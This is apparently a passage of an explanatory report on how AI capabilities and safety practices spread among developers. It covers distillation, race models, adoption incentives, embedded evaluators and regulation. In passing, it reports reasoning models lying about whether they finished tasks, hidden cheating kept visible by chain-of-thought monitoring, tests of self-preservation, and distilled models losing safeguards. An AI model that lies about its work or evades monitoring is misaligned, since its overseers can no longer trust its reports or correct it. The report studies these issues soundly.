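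Before OPT-175B was released, developers mostly got similar models through what Cottier calls incremental research, in which they modestly changed a published method and trained their own model. Afterwards, more people had OPT-175B's weights than had ever built a similar model, so open publication became the main channel. Cottier doubted that independent discovery had played much part. He estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, someone else would have taken another six months to discover either, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months.

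Computing power was the biggest obstacle. Cottier estimated that it cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project. He put the total computing cost of GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, at about $49 million, and that of OPT-175B at about $6 million. Better chips explain part of the fall, and public software and research also made the work easier.

Talent was the next biggest obstacle, and money could partly replace it. With a computing budget of $2 million, a developer would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could make more mistakes, so about four people with two years' relevant experience between them would have been enough. The volunteer group EleutherAI had tried to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

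DeepMind and Google already had the money, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thought they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding the spread of such models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools.

RLHF added little to the computing cost of pretraining, so any company that could afford to pretrain a model could also afford RLHF. Developers also needed human preference comparisons and people who could make reinforcement learning work. Shared datasets later reduced the first need, and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the second. Smaller developers still had no good base model to train with these methods until someone published one. Open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mistral's therefore helped spread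 alignment methods as well as capability.

Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less about language models than they had in the previous three years. A few months later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and most details of its training. Papers have probably described the newest methods less completely since then.

### How far behind open-weight models are

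Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the lag. When they instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

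On a capability index that combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The gap may be longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models often do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. That analysis may overstate the gap, however, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

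The lag also varies by skill. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. The leading open model in that comparison, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

None of these figures measures safety. An open-weight model could match a closed one's score after four months and still be much worse, or better, at refusing harmful requests. Nobody has produced a similar estimate for how far a system tries to do what people intend, and doing so would be hard. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined rose with capability, so an apparent four-month lag in safety might only reflect the lag in capability.

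The capability lag still matters for safety because it limits how long one company's precautions can keep a dangerous ability from the public. Even if the developer of a closed model blocks a harmful ability perfectly, an open-weight model may have the same ability only about half a year later, with whatever precautions its own developer chose.

### Copying a model through its answers

Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but it can also transfer a great deal of skill from another company's model. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. On AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less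 computing power. That would narrow but not close the tenfold gap in computing power between the leaders and many Chinese developers.

By 2026, American companies were accusing Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale, against their terms of service. Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in the same month.

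Later claims were larger. In June, Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that people linked to Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked the core of the activity to Moonshot, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

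Outsiders can't confirm most of this. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would settle it, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic also has interests at stake, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese industry researcher calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

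The evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers at all is better, because some have described doing so. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

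People disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had closed some of the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's counts of exchanges don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

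Distillation is also the channel that a leading developer can most easily restrict. Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new defences had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. The same article cites anonymous sources who said these defences had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models.

### How a method can spread without its safety effect

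Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though its announcement gives no test results. The model s1.1-32B provides some support for this. Its makers trained an ordinary assistant on reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 had written, and the assistant became much more likely to answer harmful questions, although they hadn't tried to remove its safeguards. Someone who copies a model by sending it only programming questions collects no examples of refusals. Copying also misses the filters that Anthropic runs around Claude, because they aren't part of its answers.

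But distillation can copy safe behaviour if the copier chooses to include it. Training s1.1-32B on the SafeChain examples, which another DeepSeek model wrote, roughly halved its rate of harmful answers.

The same is true of RLHF, because the reward model learns whatever its owner chooses to reward. Meta and Hugging Face drew on much of the same public research and released their models within three months of each other. Meta trained a reward model for safety. Hugging Face removed much of the alignment in Zephyr's training data, and reported that this made the model more helpful and raised its score on MT-Bench. It also warned that Zephyr was likely to produce problematic text if asked. Both companies adopted a method that came from alignment research, but only Meta used it to make a model refuse harmful requests.

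A developer can also use these methods for purposes their inventors would dislike. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's training. It also claims that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train models to steer away from censored topics. If so, the training would make DeepSeek's models do more of what DeepSeek intends and less of what many users want. RLHF doesn't determine whose intentions come first when they conflict.

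Even when a developer publishes the weights of a carefully aligned model, anyone with the necessary skill can retrain it for other purposes.

The part of a method that shows up in a model's ordinary answers spreads most reliably, since rivals can see it, test it and collect examples of it. Behaviour in rare situations, or when nobody is checking, is harder to pick up from outside. A developer who wants to copy that behaviour needs the original training method, tests that can detect whether a model has it, and a reason to pay for both.

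## When rivals adopt a safety method

A rival that has learned how a safety method works still has to decide whether to use it. If it cares only about its own profit, it will adopt the method when

g + p·h > c

Here g is what the method adds to the value of the product, and p is how much it lowers the probability of a serious accident. The loss that the company itself would bear in that accident is h, and c is the cost of the method, including any business the company loses by using it. Society gains from adoption when

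g + p·H > c

where H is the whole loss, including the part that falls on other people. RLHF spread because g was larger than c, so companies didn't need to think about accidents at all. The two conditions come apart when a method does little for the product and outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

Suppose a safety method costs a company $3 million, adds nothing to its product, and lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $100 million and society as a whole $1 billion. On average the method would save the company $1 million, which is less than it costs, so the company would decline it even though it would save society $10 million. Researchers could change the company's decision by getting the cost below $1 million or by finding a version that adds more than $2 million to the product's value. A legislature could change it by making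 the company liable for more than $300 million of the damage.

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If this company is worth $250 million, it will decline the method even when the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes. Liability also couldn't be enforced after an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

Part of the cost may depend on what rivals do. Suppose the method costs only $500,000 to run, and the other $2.5 million is profit lost to rivals because the method makes the product slower. If every company adopts it, all the products are equally slow and no company loses that profit to rivals. Each company then pays $500,000 for a benefit of $1 million, so each would vote for a rule requiring all of them to adopt the method. Without the rule, each would rather leave the method out and take the others' customers. The formula also understates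 society's case for adoption, since profit that moves from one company to another isn't a loss to society.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. With probability s, the winner's AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

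Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all n teams have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

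s = µ/(e·n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. If µ is small, skill matters little and a team can win by taking risks, so safety is low. With µ set at 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
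| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. Knowledge is also dangerous, because a team has a reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close behind. But at the lower level of enmity, letting every team see all the teams' results is safer than letting each see only its own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead doesn't need to take risks.

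In the model, the winner takes everything, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. The last assumption excludes methods like RLHF that make a system both safer and more capable. Such a method would raise a team's score, so every team would already be using it. The model is therefore about the precautions left after companies have adopted every one that helps them compete.

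*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which a lab that loses the race still keeps something. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins a commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the fortunes of all three. When one lab speeds up, it also endangers the other two, but it counts only its own expected loss. This is the gap between h and H, and it would be wider if Gan also counted harm to everyone outside the labs.

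Gan works out how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it:

racing lab: N·r + κ(N − 1)π

common rule for all labs: r

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, here 0.25%. The contest adds the term with κ, which measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π, the prize's share of the industry's value. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. The racing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

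These percentages aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model can show how the labs' incentives interact. For example, if one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. A lab that had promised to keep to the common pace would gain by breaking its promise.

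### When safety gets cheaper

The adoption condition suggests that alignment researchers should try to reduce c. However, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* that a safety breakthrough may not always lead to safer systems, because companies can use the improvement to take on more risk elsewhere, much as drivers might go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

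Suppose a system's risk of disaster is two percentage points for every unit of performance. A company sells a system with a performance of 10, so the risk is 20%. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. If the company keeps the same performance, the risk falls to 10%. If it doubles the performance to beat a rival, the risk goes back to 20%. But if nobody can yet build anything with a performance above 12, the risk can't exceed 12%.

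Modeling Cooperation, the group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, concludes from this that safety research may help most when companies are reckless, because they are already near the limit of what they can build and have no room to take more risk. Somewhat careful companies could still take more risk, and a small safety breakthrough may lead them to do so, so only a large one is sure to help.

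The model assumes that everyone learns of the breakthrough and that companies choose freely between safety and performance. It also ignores the possibility that safer methods help researchers raise the limit of performance, which would bring back some of the risk. A breakthrough can increase the overall danger only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. They respond by racing faster, which raises the risk to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

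Helping the more careful developer can backfire too. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

Real people may respond to their place in a race more than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a state that is behind a moderately hostile leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

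### Practices other than RLHF

RLHF is a poor test of the adoption condition, because customers could see the benefit. Other practices give companies weaker commercial reasons to adopt them:

| Practice | Who adopted it, and when | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a specification of how models should behave | Anthropic, May 2023; OpenAI, May 2024 | Guides training, tells customers what to expect, costs little |
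| Keeping the chain of thought out of the training reward | OpenAI, with o1 in September 2024; DeepSeek's R1 did not follow it | Keeps cheating visible to the developer |
| Testing a rival's models | OpenAI and Anthropic, mid-2025 | Better tests, public trust |
| Frontier safety policies, which say what precautions a dangerous ability would trigger | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; others later | A rival's example, pressure from governments |
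| Embedding outside evaluators in the company | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged it in September 2026 | Recent accidents, public alarm |

Rivals' adoption of behaviour specifications is the easiest to explain. A developer that trains its models against a written specification already has one, and publishing it helps business customers decide whether to rely on the product. The specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave, but it doesn't show how often the model complies.

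A developer that wants to monitor its models has a reason not to reward or penalize their chain of thought in training, as OpenAI's experiment on hidden cheating showed. When OpenAI released o1, it said it couldn't train the model's reasoning to comply with its policies or please users if the reasoning was to remain useful for monitoring. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to preserve this kind of monitoring. But outsiders can't see the training, so they have to rely on each company's account of what it rewards.

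OpenAI gave up little by following the practice, because it already hid o1's raw reasoning from customers, partly so that rivals couldn't copy it. DeepSeek shows R1's reasoning to users. DeepSeek rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, and judged both the reasoning and the answer when training it to be harmless. A company that displays the reasoning has a commercial motive to train the model to make it presentable, but this training may make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. Some safety methods create the same conflict. Sun and colleagues, for example, rewarded models for reasoning that correctly identified the danger in a request.

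OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. The tests covered sycophancy, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts at self-preservation, among other things. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, which is more believable coming from a rival than from OpenAI itself. Anthropic found more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude was good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's but weaker at resisting some jailbreaks.

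Neither company had to give up much for the exercise. Both had newer models by the time they published, and each could find faults in the other's tests as well as its models. The exercise also didn't stop them from competing. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month, over a possible breach of its terms of use.

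Frontier safety policies have spread the furthest. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as the first of its kind, and by the Paris AI summit in February 2025 more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety and security plans. Governments had asked for these commitments at an earlier summit in Seoul, so the spread doesn't prove that rivals copied Anthropic of their own accord.

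The policies were also vague, as Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, admits in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. He suggests that critics pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they left open. This is a fair way to judge a young field, but it works only if the revisions are improvements, and a company might also revise a policy to weaken a promise that proved expensive.

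AI companies have adopted safety practices unevenly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for its preparations to control AI smarter than people. The grades depend on the institute's strong views about what companies should do, but they would probably be closer together if safety practices spread as easily as RLHF.

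### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic's leaders call their strategy a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says a company can show by example that responsible practices are possible and then use market-like forces to bring its rivals along. His best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

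In the adoption condition, this raises g for practices that customers never notice. Researchers are scarce and expensive, so a practice that attracts a few good ones may pay for itself even if it doesn't improve the product. thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what researchers care about. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence and that its example draws rivals into the race.

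Adam Gleave doubted in 2019 that commercial incentives would be enough. By late 2025 he was asking researchers to make better use of them. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) argued that without widespread international regulation, safety techniques should improve models so much that every developer wants to use them. He noted that no law requires companies to use RLHF, but a company that didn't would be at a disadvantage. He also said that for many risks people are only as safe as the least safe model, since criminals will look for the one that is easiest to misuse. A safety method may therefore do little to prevent misuse if even one company ignores it.

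Gleave also argued that g stays low partly because customers can't see how models compare. He thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie to them about whether it had finished a task. Sceptics point out that customers complained about early reasoning models that lied about their work but kept using them because the models were more capable than the honest alternatives. Better comparisons would affect only customers who would choose a more honest model over a more capable one.

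Optimists reply that if a single company showed it could build very capable AI safely and still make money, its rivals could no longer claim that this was impossible. Customers who couldn't follow the technical argument could rely on an auditor who did. An aligned product also benefits its buyer, whereas buying from an ethical supplier mostly benefits other people. But customers can't tell an aligned product from a misaligned one if both behave equally well in ordinary use.

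### The embedded-evaluator pledge

On 12 September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. He wanted them to check that the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) records that Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do it too. This was a very quick race to the top, since OpenAI matched its main rival's promise within hours even though doing so did nothing to improve its product.

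Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with talks about the reviews who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

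Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already had a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

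OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms, which thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, were narrower than Altman's promise:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is still under discussion |
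| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell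 it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, who said afterwards that the company was backing away from its pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. thezvi thinks the pledge remains unmet but is glad the work is happening, because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to hire them.

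The adoption condition fits this episode well. Announcing outside evaluators earned both companies goodwill and required almost nothing of them. Letting evaluators read everyone's messages would earn little more goodwill and would put trade secrets at risk. OpenAI made a similar announcement within hours, but two months later it had agreed to only some of the access to messages. It still did more than it would have done if Anthropic had said nothing.

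Even full access would not make evaluators' conclusions reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results reveal much about behaviour outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). If the science behind an evaluation is weak, rivals can copy it and learn little.

### Secrecy and conditional pauses

Amodei's argument depends on rivals learning what works, but Gleave noted in 2025 that leading developers were keeping more of their methods secret. Critics of the race to the top say that most of the safety research that companies share has little to do with their products, such as studies of models' inner workings or of models deliberately given faults. These critics expect a company that solved alignment to treat the solution as valuable intellectual property.

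Anthropic's publication of inoculation prompting is a counterexample, since the company said it was using the method to train Claude. A company also has less reason to keep such a method secret than a technique that makes a model better at programming, because rivals who copy it gain few customers. Companies are therefore most likely to keep secret the methods with the largest g, which are also the ones rivals would most want to adopt. This problem didn't arise with RLHF, partly because OpenAI published it before anyone knew how valuable it was.

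In Gan's model, complete openness about capability research would end the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that suits them all. Gan doesn't expect this of real companies, which publish late and keep some research private. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Anthropic's scaling policy is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment. The original policy said that the company would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The revised policy put more weight on publishing risk reports and plans for safety work.

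A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while equally capable rivals carried on, it would lose money and influence, and the world might be little safer. Gan's model supports the claim that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. But a company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing, because no rival is close enough to overtake it.

But under Anthropic's rule, only a company with a significant lead would have to pause, and at most one company can have such a lead. If every developer adopted the rule and the leading two were level, neither would have to stop, however dangerous their models were, even though that is when people would most want a pause. A better rule for a close race would be for each company to pause if the others did. Anthropic moved closer to that in September, when Amodei called for companies in democratic countries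 to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. The pauses of 2026 were a company's response to its own systems' misbehaviour and didn't depend on such an agreement.

### What the law adds

The main agreement among American companies is voluntary and has no penalties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could reduce the danger only by getting labs to put more effort into safety.

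A law can add a penalty to the company's side of the calculation. If f is the fine for leaving a method out and q is the probability of having to pay it, a company adopts the method when

g + p·h + q·f > c

A fine has an advantage over liability because a regulator can impose it before anything goes wrong. That matters for accidents so large that no company could pay for the damage.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.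 In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. If the company put the chance of a maximum fine at 20%, it would spend up to $300 million to avoid the European one and up to $200,000 to avoid a single Californian one. Bad publicity and the risk of further violations would raise both figures, but the company could still treat the Californian fine as a minor expense.

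Both laws are better at making companies disclose and assess risks than at making them adopt a particular method. California's law holds a company to a framework it writes itself. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from making its promise to pause conditional. But the law makes a promise harder to break quietly, and it requires a framework from companies that would never have published one to attract recruits. Neither law requires developers to keep the chain of thought out of the training reward or to let evaluators read internal messages.

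Neither law sets a common pace for the industry, and companies may need a government's help to set one themselves. Rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, which is meant to stop companies from agreeing to hold back. Amodei acknowledges in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. He wants companies to start on voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly.
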